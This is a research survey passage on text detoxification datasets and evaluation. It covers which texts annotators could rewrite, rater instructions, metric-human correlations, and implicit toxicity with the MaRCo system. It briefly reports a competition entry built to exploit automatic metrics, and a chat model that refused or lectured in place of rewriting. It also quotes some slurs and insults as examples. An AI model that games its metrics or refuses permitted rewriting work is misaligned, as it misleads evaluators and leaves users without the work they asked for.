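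The advantage of training on human-written pairs over other methods has since narrowed. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) compared systems in nine languages. A multilingual model trained on 400 pairs per language averaged a joint score of 0.282, while GPT-4 averaged 0.324 with only a few examples in its prompt. The human rewrites scored 0.608.

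### Texts that nobody could rewrite

Workers could refuse to rewrite a sentence, and this determined what ended up in the data. Logacheva and colleagues list sentences that no worker who tried could rewrite, grouped by the reason given. One that workers called toxic in content is "they simply are too stupid to do otherwise." A worker did rewrite "some idiots no longer believe in national sovereignty" by changing "idiots" to "people", which removed the insult and kept the claim about sovereignty. The first sentence makes no claim apart from the insult.

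Refusals were common in almost every language. The table shows how many candidate texts yielded a usable rewrite. For Hindi, German and Arabic, it instead shows how many the annotators judged possible to rewrite.

| Language | Source of the candidates | Candidates | Usable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | Tweets with words from an obscenity list | 2,700 | 2,122 | 79% |
| Chinese | Posts with one to five toxic words | 1,380 | 1,031 | 75% |
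| English | Jigsaw, Reddit and Twitter | 21,000 | 12,610 | 60% |
| Arabic | Collections of hateful and abusive posts | 2,100 | 1,181 | 56% |
| Spanish | Hate speech data and tweets with rude words | 720 | 337 | 47% |
| Hindi | Posts labelled offensive or profane | 2,328 | 1,007 | 43% |
| Amharic | Tweets labelled offensive | 2,995 | 1,000 | 33% |
| German | Offensive and hateful comments, mostly political | 3,521 | 1,103 | 31% |
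| Japanese | An anonymous discussion forum | 3,488 | 600 | 17% |

These differences reflect the sources more than the languages. The Ukrainian researchers searched for obscene words, which a writer can often replace. Most of the rejected Japanese posts were toxic as a whole, which Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, attribute to the forum's anonymity. The same pattern appears within English. Writers produced accepted rewrites for 71% of the Reddit sentences but only 44% of the Jigsaw ones. Edits to common swear words made up 28% of all changes in the Reddit sentences and 3% in the Jigsaw ones.

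Not all the rejected texts were judged impossible to detoxify. The Chinese annotators chose between "neutral", "toxic but can be rewritten" and "toxic and cannot be rewritten", and the 349 texts left out include both neutral and unrewritable ones. Amharic annotators could reject a tweet as hate speech, as normal speech or as impossible to decide. Dementieva and colleagues describe both procedures in their overview of the 2024 competition but do not break the rejections down by reason. A single researcher sorted the Hindi posts and a single doctoral student the Japanese ones, while the Arabic texts were sorted by majority vote.

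Other teams removed difficult texts before any writer saw them. For French, Dementieva and colleagues report using the language model Llama 3.1 to filter out sentences it classified as impossible to detoxify. The filter removed about 50% of Reddit sentences with a toxicity score of 75 or more out of 100, but only 22% of those between 50 and 75. By these figures, the highly toxic sentences fell from about a fifth of the candidates to about a seventh.

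In *DETOXIFY-IT*, De Ruvo, Muti and colleagues (2025) used Perspective API scores to filter Italian tweets, keeping only those with a toxicity score between 0.15 and 0.7, an identity-attack score of at most 0.5 and a threat score of at most 0.2. They also dropped three categories of misogynistic tweets (sexual harassment, dominance and discredit) as too hateful to detoxify.

All results on such data therefore describe texts that someone had already found possible, or at least likely to be possible, to rewrite. Logacheva and colleagues also checked their test set by hand and removed any remaining sentences that could not be detoxified. If every excluded sentence counted as a failure, their model's 76% success rate would fall to about 46%. That figure is too low, since some of the excluded sentences were meaningless or not toxic, but 76% is too high an estimate for toxic messages in general.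 The gap would be much larger for Japanese, where five out of six candidates were dropped.

The selection also makes reducing toxicity and preserving meaning look more compatible than they are, because it removes the texts in which toxicity and meaning are hardest to separate. The researchers excluded most implicit toxicity because of this difficulty. These texts have no reference rewrites, so a reference-based test cannot include them.

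In practice, a rewriter will receive texts that cannot be detoxified without changing their meaning. A model trained only on successful pairs has no examples of refusals to learn from, so it will produce some rewrite of "they simply are too stupid to do otherwise", and that rewrite must be either insulting or unfaithful. De Ruvo and colleagues avoided this with the two general language models they tested, which could answer that such a text was impossible to detoxify.

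### Deletion as a last resort

In 2025 the PAN organisers added test data in Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Dementieva and colleagues told the teams that writers should rephrase toxic words and delete them only when no neutral alternative existed. The 2024 criteria included no such preference.

There is evidence that many earlier writers had deleted a lot, although the organisers do not say they had deleted too much. For their study of nine languages, Dementieva and colleagues had GPT-4 describe how each toxic text had been rewritten, and then counted the kinds of edit. Deletions accounted for 60% of the edits in Spanish, 47% in Hindi, 45% in Amharic and 44% in German, compared with 27% in English and only 14% in Chinese, where writers nearly always rephrased. One of the English examples that the researchers gave GPT-4 as a model answer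 just deletes "damn" from "damn those young mothers driving their children to daycare", which removes the speaker's anger and leaves a phrase with no main verb.

References like these favour systems that delete words. Logacheva and colleagues also computed BLEU, which measures how many word sequences an output shares with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their trained model scored 64.5 and plain deletion of swear words scored 61.2, a small gap given that human judges passed 76% of the model's outputs and 21% of the deletions. Logacheva and colleagues attributed deletion's strong automatic results to the reference writers, who had often deleted swear words too.

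The new rule improved only part of the 2025 test, because the organisers reused the 2024 pairs for the nine older languages. The competition therefore compared systems with references written under two standards.

### Consensus in Italian and a list of errors in Hebrew

Small expert teams could apply more detailed rules than a crowd could. In *APPDIA* (2022), sociolinguists had already rewritten offensive Reddit comments. The Italian and Hebrew teams each had to find a way to get several careful writers to follow the same standard.

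The Italian team checked its rewrites through discussion. One annotator rewrote the first 100 of 600 texts, and then all three annotators reviewed them together. They repeated the review after 300 and 600 texts and kept only rewrites on which all three agreed. A fourth expert suggested small improvements. The annotators' agreement came from discussion, so it shows that they had a common standard but not that other readers would share it.

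De Ruvo and colleagues allowed mild rudeness in their rewrites. In one pair, they replaced strong Italian swear words with "dannazione" and "che cavolo", roughly "damn it" and "what the heck", which keeps the exasperation. The human rewrites had an average non-toxicity score of 0.677 on the Perspective API, compared with 0.421 for the originals and 0.864 for GPT-4o-mini's outputs.

When the team trained an existing detoxification model further on 240 of these human rewrites, its content similarity rose from 0.900 to 0.942, but its non-toxicity fell from 0.770 to 0.624. Its joint score fell from 0.542 to 0.493, which was lower than the 0.534 achieved by deleting words on a list. De Ruvo and colleagues explain that the original model often removed toxic phrases along with their negative connotation, while the retrained model preserved the connotation.

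According to Dementieva and colleagues, the Hebrew team's annotators corrected drafts by a language model and had to avoid five errors: softening too much, omitting key content, introducing new information, using imprecise synonyms and leaving toxic language in. Four of the five concern meaning. The rule against softening too much matters most for the trade-off, because it means a rewrite can be wrong for being too gentle. The ParaDetox checks set no limit on softening, so a writer worried about failing the offence check had a strong incentive to be as mild as possible.

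Two annotators independently corrected the first 100 drafts, and a third person settled the differences. The cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.888 with one embedding model and 0.937 with another. These scores are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because both annotators started from the same drafts. For the other 500 sentences, one person wrote and another corrected. The Italian procedure lets a group settle cases that no rule covers, but the Hebrew list is easier to hand to a new team.

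### What the French rewrites lost

The French team tried language models as writers, found biases in their rewrites and gave the job to a single person, a native speaker with a doctorate in computational linguistics. Another language model, Qwen2.5, then judged the 600 rewrites. It rated 96% of them not offensive and placed them on a five-point scale for content:

| Rating | Share of rewrites |
|---|---|
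| Same content | 10.8% |
| Slight change in tone | 61.6% |
| Reduced emotional intensity | 24.3% |
| Content not fully preserved | 3.0% |
| Content not preserved | 0.3% |

Dementieva and colleagues interpret this as strong content preservation. The rewrites preserved meaning in 96.7% of cases if meaning covers only assertions and requests, but in only 10.8% if it also includes the speaker's attitude. The scale is closer to the first definition, because it ranks any change of tone or intensity as a smaller loss than a change of content. The organisers report the model's ratings but no human ones, so the exact shares are uncertain, but an expert who removes the swearing from an angry sentence will almost always make it less intense.

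### Replacing the writers

In *LLM in the Loop*, GPT-4o-mini replaced human workers in all three ParaDetox tasks, using the original toxic sentences. BART preserved more of the content when trained on the human rewrites than on the machine rewrites (similarity of 0.85 compared with 0.70), but its outputs were less often fluent (0.71 compared with 0.91). Non-toxicity was nearly the same. The paper calls the two datasets comparable, although the gain in fluency from the machine rewrites came with a considerable loss of similarity. *SynthDetoxM* (2025) cites an earlier English experiment in which models trained on synthetic pairs matched those trained on human pairs in automatic scores and did better with human raters.

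The researchers then applied the procedure to 11,905 hateful posts. GPT-4o-mini at first refused to rewrite 4,103 of them, and a second prompt recovered 474. The finished dataset has 8,276 pairs, exactly the number of posts the model rewrote. The model's own checks of meaning and toxicity therefore seem to have rejected nothing, even though hate speech was the kind of text human writers had most often found impossible to detoxify.

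## How raters are asked to judge a rewrite, 2021 to 2024

Researchers treat human ratings as the standard for checking automatic scores, but few studies ask raters how much loss of meaning they would accept for a given drop in toxicity. Raters usually answer one question each about toxicity, content and fluency, and the researchers combine the answers with a formula.

The usual way of rating detoxified text comes from style transfer in general. *A Review of Human Evaluation for Style Transfer* (Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) found that 69 of 97 papers used human raters. Raters usually scored each output by itself, most often from 1 to 5, with separate scores for style, meaning and fluency. Most of the papers dealt with sentiment or formality, and at most three with profanity or offensive language. *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer* (Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues,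 2021) looked at 23 papers on formality. Seventeen computed an overall automatic score, and only about 40% of those also had people judge overall quality. Where the 23 papers reported both human and automatic evaluations, the two disagreed about the best system 40% of the time.

Most papers also say little about how they collected their ratings. In the larger review, 45% of the human evaluations did not make clear who the raters were, and only 20% of the papers reported how much raters agreed. Two years later, *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues, 2023) found 68 papers with human ratings, 67 of which omitted at least one basic detail, such as the number of raters or the questionnaire design. The 68 papers used 24 different rating schemes, and only two of them found a statistically significant difference between systems.

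### Separate yes-or-no questions

Some detoxification researchers have published their instructions in full. Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer*, adapted theirs from a study of Russian systems the year before. The raters applied these rules:

| Question | A rewrite passes if | A rewrite fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Is this text offensive? | It contains no aggression or offence, though covert aggression and sarcasm are acceptable | It contains open aggression or swear words, or makes no sense |
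| Do the sentences mean the same? | It keeps all the content, apart from losses that detoxification makes inevitable, such as "idiot" becoming "person" | Its main intent differs, part of the sense is missing or changed, or it makes no sense |
| Is this text correct? | It is at least as fluent as the original | It is less fluent than the original |

Because raters are told to accept covert aggression, a system can pass the toxicity question by hiding the hostility. If it turned "you idiot" into "well done, genius", a rater following the rule would have to call the result non-toxic. The rule fits the 2022 Russian competition's definition of toxicity, which *Russian Texts Detoxification with Levenshtein Editing* (2022), a paper by one of the entrants, quotes as "insults or obscene and rude words". A good score on the toxicity question is therefore good evidence that the rude words and open attacks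 are gone, but no evidence that a reader would find the message friendly.

The rule about "idiot" and "person" largely settles what raters should count as meaning. A rewrite must keep the original's assertions and requests, but it can drop the attitude behind them. Removing the speaker's contempt therefore still counts as a full match, while shortening "I want to eat and sleep" to "I want to eat" fails. Calling the loss of attitude "inevitable" is an overstatement, since a writer could often keep some of the judgement by replacing "idiot" with a phrase such as "someone who doesn't think".

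Under the instructions, raters also judge toxicity and content independently, so a text that is still toxic can get full marks for content. This keeps them from penalizing the same fault twice. The exception is nonsense, which fails on both. A system that scores poorly on toxicity may therefore be producing nonsense rather than toxic text.

When raters answer only yes or no, a rewrite that loses one minor detail gets the same joint score of zero as one that keeps the meaning but is still insulting, and raters are not asked which is worse.

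Human ratings reversed one of the automatic results in a study by Dementieva and colleagues, who wanted to detoxify Russian without any Russian training pairs. One method translated the text into English, detoxified it there and translated it back. Another added a small trainable layer, called an adapter, to a multilingual model and trained only that layer on English pairs. The automatic content scores were almost identical (0.709 for translation and 0.705 for the adapter), and translation had the higher joint score, 0.347 against 0.303. Three annotators then judged a random sample of 50 texts. In their judgment, translation kept the content in 56% of cases and the adapter in 92%, which gave the adapter a much higher overall human score, 0.72 against 0.40. Dementieva and colleagues suggest that toxic Russian expressions are hard to translate precisely into English.

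### The Russian competition of 2022

*A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022) is the source of these instructions and their largest test in this period. The researchers organised a competition for Russian detoxification systems and had crowd workers rate every output. There were fifteen sets of rewrites for 875 test sentences: ten from the competing teams, four from the organisers' baselines and one from human writers.

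Each question was a separate job on a crowdsourcing platform, open only to native speakers. Workers had to complete a training round and score above 80% on an exam. The organisers banned anyone who fell below 70% on hidden control questions or finished a page in under 15 seconds. Between 10 and 12 workers answered each question about each sentence. The organisers combined the answers using the same kind of weighting as ParaDetox, and experts filled in the roughly 3% of labels that remained uncertain.

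One study used ten workers per question because three gave wrong labels about 10% of the time. With ten, the error rate was at most 3% for toxicity and content and 6% for fluency. Most other detoxification studies from these years used only three or four raters.

The table compares the automatic joint score with the human ratings for nine of the fifteen sets. ChrF, in the last column, measures how many short sequences of characters an output shares with a human-written reference.

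| System | Automatic joint score | Non-toxic, human | Content kept, human | Joint score, human | ChrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| ruT5-finetune | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| ruT5-large | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| ruT5-clean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| ruT5 baseline | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Human references | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
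| RoBERTa-replace | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Delete | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Duplicate | 0.24 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

The training data for the "adversarial" entry included added artificial sentences, chosen because they got the highest automatic scores. The system came first on the automatic joint score, but human raters accepted 2% of its output. Even returning the input unchanged did better, because the raters considered 11% of the original sentences non-toxic.

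Human writers came eleventh of fifteen in the automatic ratings and first in the human ones, but the raters still rejected 35% of their rewrites on at least one question. Only 11% failed on fluency, so at least 24% must have failed on toxicity or content, although all of them had passed checks on both when the organisers collected the data. One group of workers can easily reject a rewrite that another group accepted, particularly if its instructions are stricter.

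ruT5-clean, the best competing system in the human ratings, kept the content more often than the human writers did and removed the toxicity less often. The two joint scores are nearly equal, at 0.63 and 0.65. Whether people would like the two sets of rewrites equally well is another matter, and the study did not ask them.

### How far the metrics agreed with people

A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the systems in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Logacheva and colleagues computed it for the systems' average scores and for individual sentences:

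| Score | Across systems | Across sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.376 | 0.418 |
| Content | 0.031 | 0.251 |
| Fluency | 0.288 | 0.015 |
| Joint | 0.350 | 0.141 |

Across systems, the automatic content score had almost no relation to the human one, but it had a strong negative correlation (−0.776) with the human toxicity rating. The more similar a system's outputs were to their inputs, the more toxic people found them. This would be expected if embeddings count the insult as part of the content. Raters were told not to penalize the loss of "idiot", but the embedding model compared each rewrite with a sentence that still contained it. Some of the apparent conflict between reducing toxicity and preserving meaning therefore comes from how the automatic score defines content.

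The joint score's correlation of 0.350 depends heavily on two of the fifteen entries. Calculated from the published averages, the correlation is 0.66 without the adversarial system and 0.82 when the human references are also removed. The automatic score could separate ordinary systems from poor ones, but it failed on the adversarial system, which was designed to exploit it, and on the human references, which people liked best.

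It was also little help in choosing among good systems, which are the ones a researcher would want to choose from. For the six systems with the highest human scores, the correlation is −0.14, though chance may account for some of this because their human scores all lie between 0.56 and 0.63.

Logacheva and colleagues found the same weakness when they analysed each system separately. The toxicity classifier's scores matched human judgments best on Delete and RoBERTa-replace, which remove or replace individual toxic words. They matched worst on the adversarial system, whose training data favoured sentences that scored well on the metrics, and on the human references, whose phrasing is more varied. Content scores were also more reliable for RoBERTa-replace than for the T5-based systems, which paraphrase more freely. RoBERTa-replace leaves most words unchanged, so matching words is nearly enough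 to judge the meaning. Logacheva and colleagues concluded that metrics tend to be least reliable for the best systems, and that this blocks progress. Part of the drop in reliability may be statistical, since a correlation tends to shrink when nearly all of a system's outputs pass and the ratings vary little.

### The case for ChrF and BERTScore

ChrF did much better than the joint score. Its rank correlation was 0.735 with the human joint score and 0.789 with the human content rating. The published averages still give a correlation of about 0.67 without the human references, which have an obvious advantage because ChrF measures closeness to human references. Briakou and colleagues had already recommended ChrF for measuring preserved meaning in formality transfer, where it agreed well with human judgements in English, Brazilian Portuguese, French and Italian.

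The metric barely responds to toxicity. Returning the toxic input unchanged scored 0.56, about the same as the best T5-based systems, because most of a toxic sentence also appears in its polite version.

BERTScore also compares an output with a reference, but it matches words by their embeddings in context, so a synonym can count as a match. In a second set of rank correlations, BERTScore had the highest correlation with the human joint score, at 0.661. ChrF reached only 0.325, compared with 0.735 in the first set. A rank correlation uses only the order of the systems, so the two ChrF figures should agree if they cover the same entries. The published averages reproduce the 0.735, which makes the second set, and therefore the case for BERTScore, less certain. In the second set, BERTScore also had a correlation of −0.710 with non-toxicity, so a system could score well by leaving the insults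 in. Logacheva and colleagues recommended both metrics only as partial substitutes for human raters.

Dementieva and colleagues replaced all three automatic scores in 2023 and tested the new ones against the competition's human ratings. The correlation for the joint score across individual rewrites rose from 0.106 to 0.482. Of the three, fluency improved most, from −0.011 to 0.354, while content reached only 0.244. The new toxicity classifier came from *Russian Texts Detoxification with Levenshtein Editing* and was more resistant to adversarial text. The researchers trained the new content classifier partly on judgements of meaning from the Russian parallel corpus, so its scores may reflect such raters' tendency to overlook a missing insult. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* later used the same fifteen sets of rewrites to test newer metrics.

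### One grade for the whole rewrite

A single grade would seem to require raters to weigh toxicity against meaning. Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, used one to evaluate their system, DetoxLLM. The system explains why a text is toxic and rewrites it, and a separate classifier then warns the user if the meaning seems to have changed. The researchers had ChatGPT produce the training pairs, from texts on Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter. Four fluent English speakers, working in pairs, graded rewrites of 200 texts from a wider range of platforms:

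| Grade | Definition |
|---|---|
| A | Non-toxic, equivalent in meaning and fluent |
| B | Non-toxic and equivalent in meaning, with minor errors of language |
| C | Non-toxic, but only partly equivalent in meaning |
| D | Toxic, different in meaning, a copy, a refusal or seriously flawed in language |

Raters gave DetoxLLM an A or B on 67.5% of the texts that could be detoxified, compared with 40.6% for the BART model trained on ParaDetox. A BART model trained on the ChatGPT pairs reached 65.6%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the new training data rather than the larger model or its explanations. Agreement between the raters was 0.67.

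The grade definitions largely determine how raters weigh toxicity against meaning. A polite rewrite that loses part of the message gets a C, but one that keeps the whole message and a mild insult gets a D, the same grade as an unrelated sentence. Khondaker and colleagues say they consider it more important that the output is non-toxic, even if that requires a few alterations. A rater could reasonably disagree with this priority but could not express that disagreement through the grades.

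This scale was bound to give low grades to a model trained on light edits. Across all the test platforms, an automatic classifier rated only 67.9% of the ParaDetox model's outputs non-toxic, compared with 95.9% for DetoxLLM. The ParaDetox model scored higher on embedding similarity, at 82.2 to 58.1. Yet the raters gave DetoxLLM more As and Bs, both of which require equivalent meaning. One possible explanation is that embedding similarity penalises free rewording. Another is that many of the ParaDetox model's outputs kept the meaning but received a D for a remaining insult. The shares of A and B grades cannot distinguish between these explanations, because grade D covers both lost meaning and toxicity.

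Raters used two separate grades for texts that cannot be detoxified. They gave an N if the output was non-toxic, fluent and based on the input, even if the meaning had changed, and a T if it was toxic, incoherent, a copy of the input or a refusal. By this measure, DetoxLLM produced 55% less toxic output than the ParaDetox model.

With these separate grades, a system doesn't fail a test that no rewrite could pass, and researchers can include texts that ParaDetox had left out. But the grades also drop the requirement to preserve meaning, so a bland remark on the same subject as "they simply are too stupid to do otherwise" would earn an N. The rating doesn't cover DetoxLLM's warning about changed meaning, which is arguably the most useful thing the system can offer the writer of such a text. In a separate test, the classifier behind that warning was right 82.7% of the time.

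Khondaker and colleagues counted a refusal as badly as an insult, whereas De Ruvo and colleagues let models answer that a text was impossible to detoxify. Khondaker and colleagues had a practical reason to be strict, because the chat version of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, often produced refusals and lectures about respectful language instead of rewrites. The classifier rated 97.9% of its outputs non-toxic, so a scheme that rewarded refusals would have ranked it near the top.

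### A choice between two outputs

*GPT-DETOX* (Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj, 2024) instead showed three annotators a toxic sentence with two unlabelled rewrites and asked which was better, separately for toxicity, content and fluency. One rewrite came from GPT-3.5, prompted with ten human rewrites of toxic sentences that resembled the input. The other came from a model trained on the dataset in question. The table shows how often the annotators preferred GPT-3.5.

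| Dataset and rival system | Toxicity | Content | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox, BART | 76% | 81% | 84% |
| APPDIA, T5 | 78% | 80% | 76% |

The human judgments on APPDIA contradict the automatic scores. T5 and GPT-3.5 both had a joint score of 0.70, and T5 scored higher on content similarity (0.88 against 0.81) and fluency (0.98 against 0.93), but people preferred GPT-3.5 on both by a wide margin. The metrics may have been wrong, as they were about the best Russian systems. The annotators may also have let a general preference for one rewrite decide their answers to all three questions, which would explain why the six percentages are so close together. Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.45 to 0.76.

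Choosing the better of two texts is easier than rating one on a scale, and the nine-language competition of 2024 also asked raters to compare pairs for toxicity. However, win percentages depend on what a rewrite is compared with, and a rewrite can win while still being unacceptable. To learn how people weigh toxicity against meaning, a researcher would need to show them pairs in which one rewrite is politer and the other more faithful, and ask which is better overall. Park's question to 31 raters in 2026 came closer to this.

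Pesaranghader and colleagues also compared few-shot prompts, which include examples, with a zero-shot prompt, which contains only an instruction. The figures are automatic scores for the versions with no examples and with ten similar ones:

| Dataset | Prompt | STA | SIM | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | Zero-shot | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| ParaDetox | Few-shot | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| APPDIA | Zero-shot | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
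| APPDIA | Few-shot | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The examples made GPT-3.5 keep more of both the content and the toxicity. With the zero-shot prompt, the model tended to rewrite the whole sentence in a formal, wordy style, despite instructions to replace only the offensive words. With examples it edited lightly, probably because it imitated the human writers, whose edits were often light.

In one test sentence, the speaker threatens to come to somebody's house and "cut" them. The zero-shot rewrite is a polite warning of "a negative consequence", while a few-shot rewrite with randomly chosen examples contains "I will harm you". Another few-shot rewrite replaced "cut" with "confront" and got a joint score of 0.95, although the speaker still says they are coming to the house. No annotator compared rewrites from the two kinds of prompt, so it is unknown how people would have weighed lower toxicity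 against preserved meaning.

Pesaranghader and colleagues got their highest scores by running all the prompts and keeping the output that the metrics rated best for each sentence. This raised the joint score on ParaDetox from 0.77 to 0.89. However, they chose these outputs with the same measure they used to grade them, and did not include them in the human comparison. Given the adversarial entry in the Russian competition, human raters need to confirm such a gain.

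### Why raters disagree

Crowd workers in the Russian competition reached an agreement of 0.52 for toxicity, 0.45 for content and 0.39 for fluency, on the usual scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts agreed only slightly more, at 0.58, 0.46 and 0.46, which suggests that the low agreement is due more to hard questions than to careless work. The three annotators in the 2023 study agreed more, at 0.74, 0.60 and 0.71. In both studies, people agreed more on toxicity than on whether two sentences mean the same.

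Clear instructions cannot remove all disagreement about toxicity, because raters hold different beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their views. Some posts contained only harmless swearing, such as a complaint about how much a mosquito bite hurt. People with more traditional values found these posts more offensive (correlation 0.25), as did conservatives (0.17).

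The pattern reversed for posts with anti-Black content. Conservatives found these posts less offensive (−0.37), as did people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs (−0.51). Black participants rated them slightly more offensive than white participants did (averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5). Beliefs therefore predicted the ratings better than race did, though a correlation of 0.25 explains only about 6% of the variation.

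A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, found a similar pattern for anti-Black content. Conservatives also rated posts in African American English as more offensive, including some with no swearing. Sap and colleagues asked for personal reactions without defining toxicity, so the detailed rules in detoxification studies may reduce such differences.

The usual ways of combining raters' answers hide any remaining disagreement. A majority vote discards the minority's answers, and the method used in the Russian competition goes further by giving less weight to workers who often disagree with the rest. This is sensible when those workers are careless, but less so when they belong to the group that a message insults and notice something the others miss.

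Detoxification studies usually describe their raters, if at all, by language or familiarity with the task. Briakou and colleagues warned in 2021 that people with different communication norms may judge the same text differently. If one system removed all the swearing but left a racist claim in place, while another softened the claim but kept a swear word, the two could be ranked differently depending on the panel. Based on the American results, raters with traditional values would be more likely to prefer the first system, and raters more worried about hate speech would be more likely to prefer the second.

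## Toxicity without rude words, 2022 to 2026

Implicit toxicity tends to survive detoxification because most systems learned the task from swear words and open insults. The tools that check their output have the same weakness, so the problem often does not show up in the scores.

### A rewrite that passes every check

In 2023, a system that Dementieva and colleagues built changed "cretins like this rarely care about facts" to "People like this rarely care about facts". The insult is gone, but the speaker still dismisses someone as the type of person who has little regard for facts.

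A toxicity classifier trained mainly on insults and profanity has little left to detect, since none of the remaining words is offensive. An embedding model will probably rate the two sentences as very similar, because six of the seven words match and are in the same order. A human rater following the study's instructions should also accept the rewrite, because the instructions allow both covert aggression and the change from "idiot" to "person". The sentence is also fluent, so its human joint score is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, the highest possible.

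Many readers would agree with that score, since people are allowed to criticise each other. The same score is harder to defend for another output from the study. The Russian original used a homophobic slur for people who live at others' expense and compared them to parasites. The system replaced the slur, so the rewrite no longer singles out gay people, but it still compares human beings to parasites: "People living at the expense of the people are called parasites in biology".

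### What classifiers miss and corpora leave out

Skyler Hallinan and colleagues, who introduced the MaRCo system in *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo*, collected microaggressions from a blog where people post offensive remarks from everyday life. The Perspective API gave these remarks an average toxicity score of 0.27 before any rewriting, compared with 0.58 for a set of hateful posts. A system that returned every remark unchanged would therefore get an average non-toxicity score of 0.73.

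*LLM in the Loop* reports a similar result for posts that people had labelled as hate speech. A classifier rated 31% of them non-toxic before any change and 65% after a program deleted the toxic words. Content similarity was still 0.96 after the deletion, so the posts probably kept most of their content about their targets.

Other kinds of classifier have the same difficulty. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes current models as fairly good at flagging explicit hate and much worse at flagging implicit hate. *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025) gives an example from a test of two emotion classifiers, which both labelled a post "neutral" although it claimed that disabled people do not want to work and that others should make decisions for them.

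Detoxification datasets offer little help with implicit toxicity because their creators mostly left it out. Dementieva and colleagues limited the 2024 competition to rude vocabulary and excluded hateful messages that directly insult individuals or groups. They seem to have applied the second rule loosely, since their own examples include an Amharic message that calls someone filth and a Ukrainian one that calls someone a beast. They also left out sarcasm and passive aggression, and *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), by one of the next year's entrants, adds coded hate speech to the list of omissions.

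According to Dementieva and colleagues, the Hebrew team used a language model to sort forum comments into explicitly offensive, implicitly offensive and inoffensive, using a scheme that covers irony and metaphor. The team kept only the explicitly offensive comments. The Italian team dropped tweets with very low toxicity scores, although it had noted that hateful content can score as non-toxic. A good result on these tests is therefore almost no evidence of how a system handles contempt expressed without rude words.

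### MaRCo and the disagreement between two models

MaRCo detects toxicity from context instead of a list of toxic words. It uses three copies of the language model BART. Hallinan and colleagues left the base copy unchanged, fine-tuned an "expert" on a million non-toxic comments, and fine-tuned an "anti-expert" on 100,000 openly toxic ones.

The system hides each word of the input in turn, and the expert and anti-expert each predict what belongs in the gap. If P⁺ and P⁻ are their probability distributions over the vocabulary, their disagreement about word i is

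dᵢ = ½ · KL(P⁺ ‖ P⁻) + ½ · KL(P⁻ ‖ P⁺)

where KL(A ‖ B) = Σ A(x) · log(A(x) / B(x)) measures how far distribution A departs from distribution B. (The paper calls d the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is a related but different quantity.) The system divides each d by the average and masks every word whose result is above 1.2.

It then writes a new sentence word by word. Each candidate word gets the score

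z + α₁ · z⁺ − α₂ · z⁻

where z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the scores from the base model, the expert and the anti-expert. The base model has access to the original sentence, while the other two see only the masked version. The researchers set α₁ to 1.5 and α₂ to between 4.25 and 5, so avoiding the anti-expert's choices counts about three times as much as following the expert's.

An earlier example was "because ain't nobody got time to pick all that cotton", which CondBERT and ParaGeDi failed to fix. Suppose the base model scores "cotton" at 9 and "up" at 4, the expert scores them at 2 and 3, and the anti-expert at 4 and 3. (These numbers are invented.) With α₂ = 5, the totals are

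cotton: 9 + 1.5 × 2 − 5 × 4 = −8

up: 4 + 1.5 × 3 − 5 × 3 = −6.5

"Up" scores highest, and MaRCo's actual output was "pick all that up". But only the base model has access to the deleted word, and it mainly favours restoring that word. Nothing else in the formula favours a replacement with a similar meaning.

Hallinan and colleagues tested MaRCo on the microaggressions, on subtly biased Reddit posts from the Social Bias Frames collection, and on DynaHate. In the table, toxicity is the average Perspective score, and BERTScore measures similarity to the input.

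| Texts | Score | Original | CondBERT | ParaGeDi | MaRCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microaggressions | Toxicity | 0.272 | 0.148 | 0.172 | 0.141 |
| Microaggressions | BERTScore | | 0.964 | 0.929 | 0.954 |
| Social Bias Frames | Toxicity | 0.344 | 0.190 | 0.192 | 0.186 |
| Social Bias Frames | BERTScore | | 0.961 | 0.923 | 0.946 |
| DynaHate | Toxicity | 0.578 | 0.293 | 0.323 | 0.277 |
| DynaHate | BERTScore | | 0.950 | 0.912 | 0.936 |

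MaRCo's outputs had the lowest toxicity on all three datasets, but their scores were at most 0.016 below CondBERT's. In the later comparison by Bhan and colleagues, MaRCo had the lowest style accuracy of four systems on all three.

The human evaluation was more favourable to MaRCo. Three crowd workers compared each pair of rewrites, for 75 texts from each validation and test set. They chose MaRCo's rewrite as the less toxic one 2.2 times as often as CondBERT's and 1.9 times as often as ParaGeDi's. The margin was widest on the two sets with subtler toxicity, which is good evidence that MaRCo detects offence that the older systems miss.

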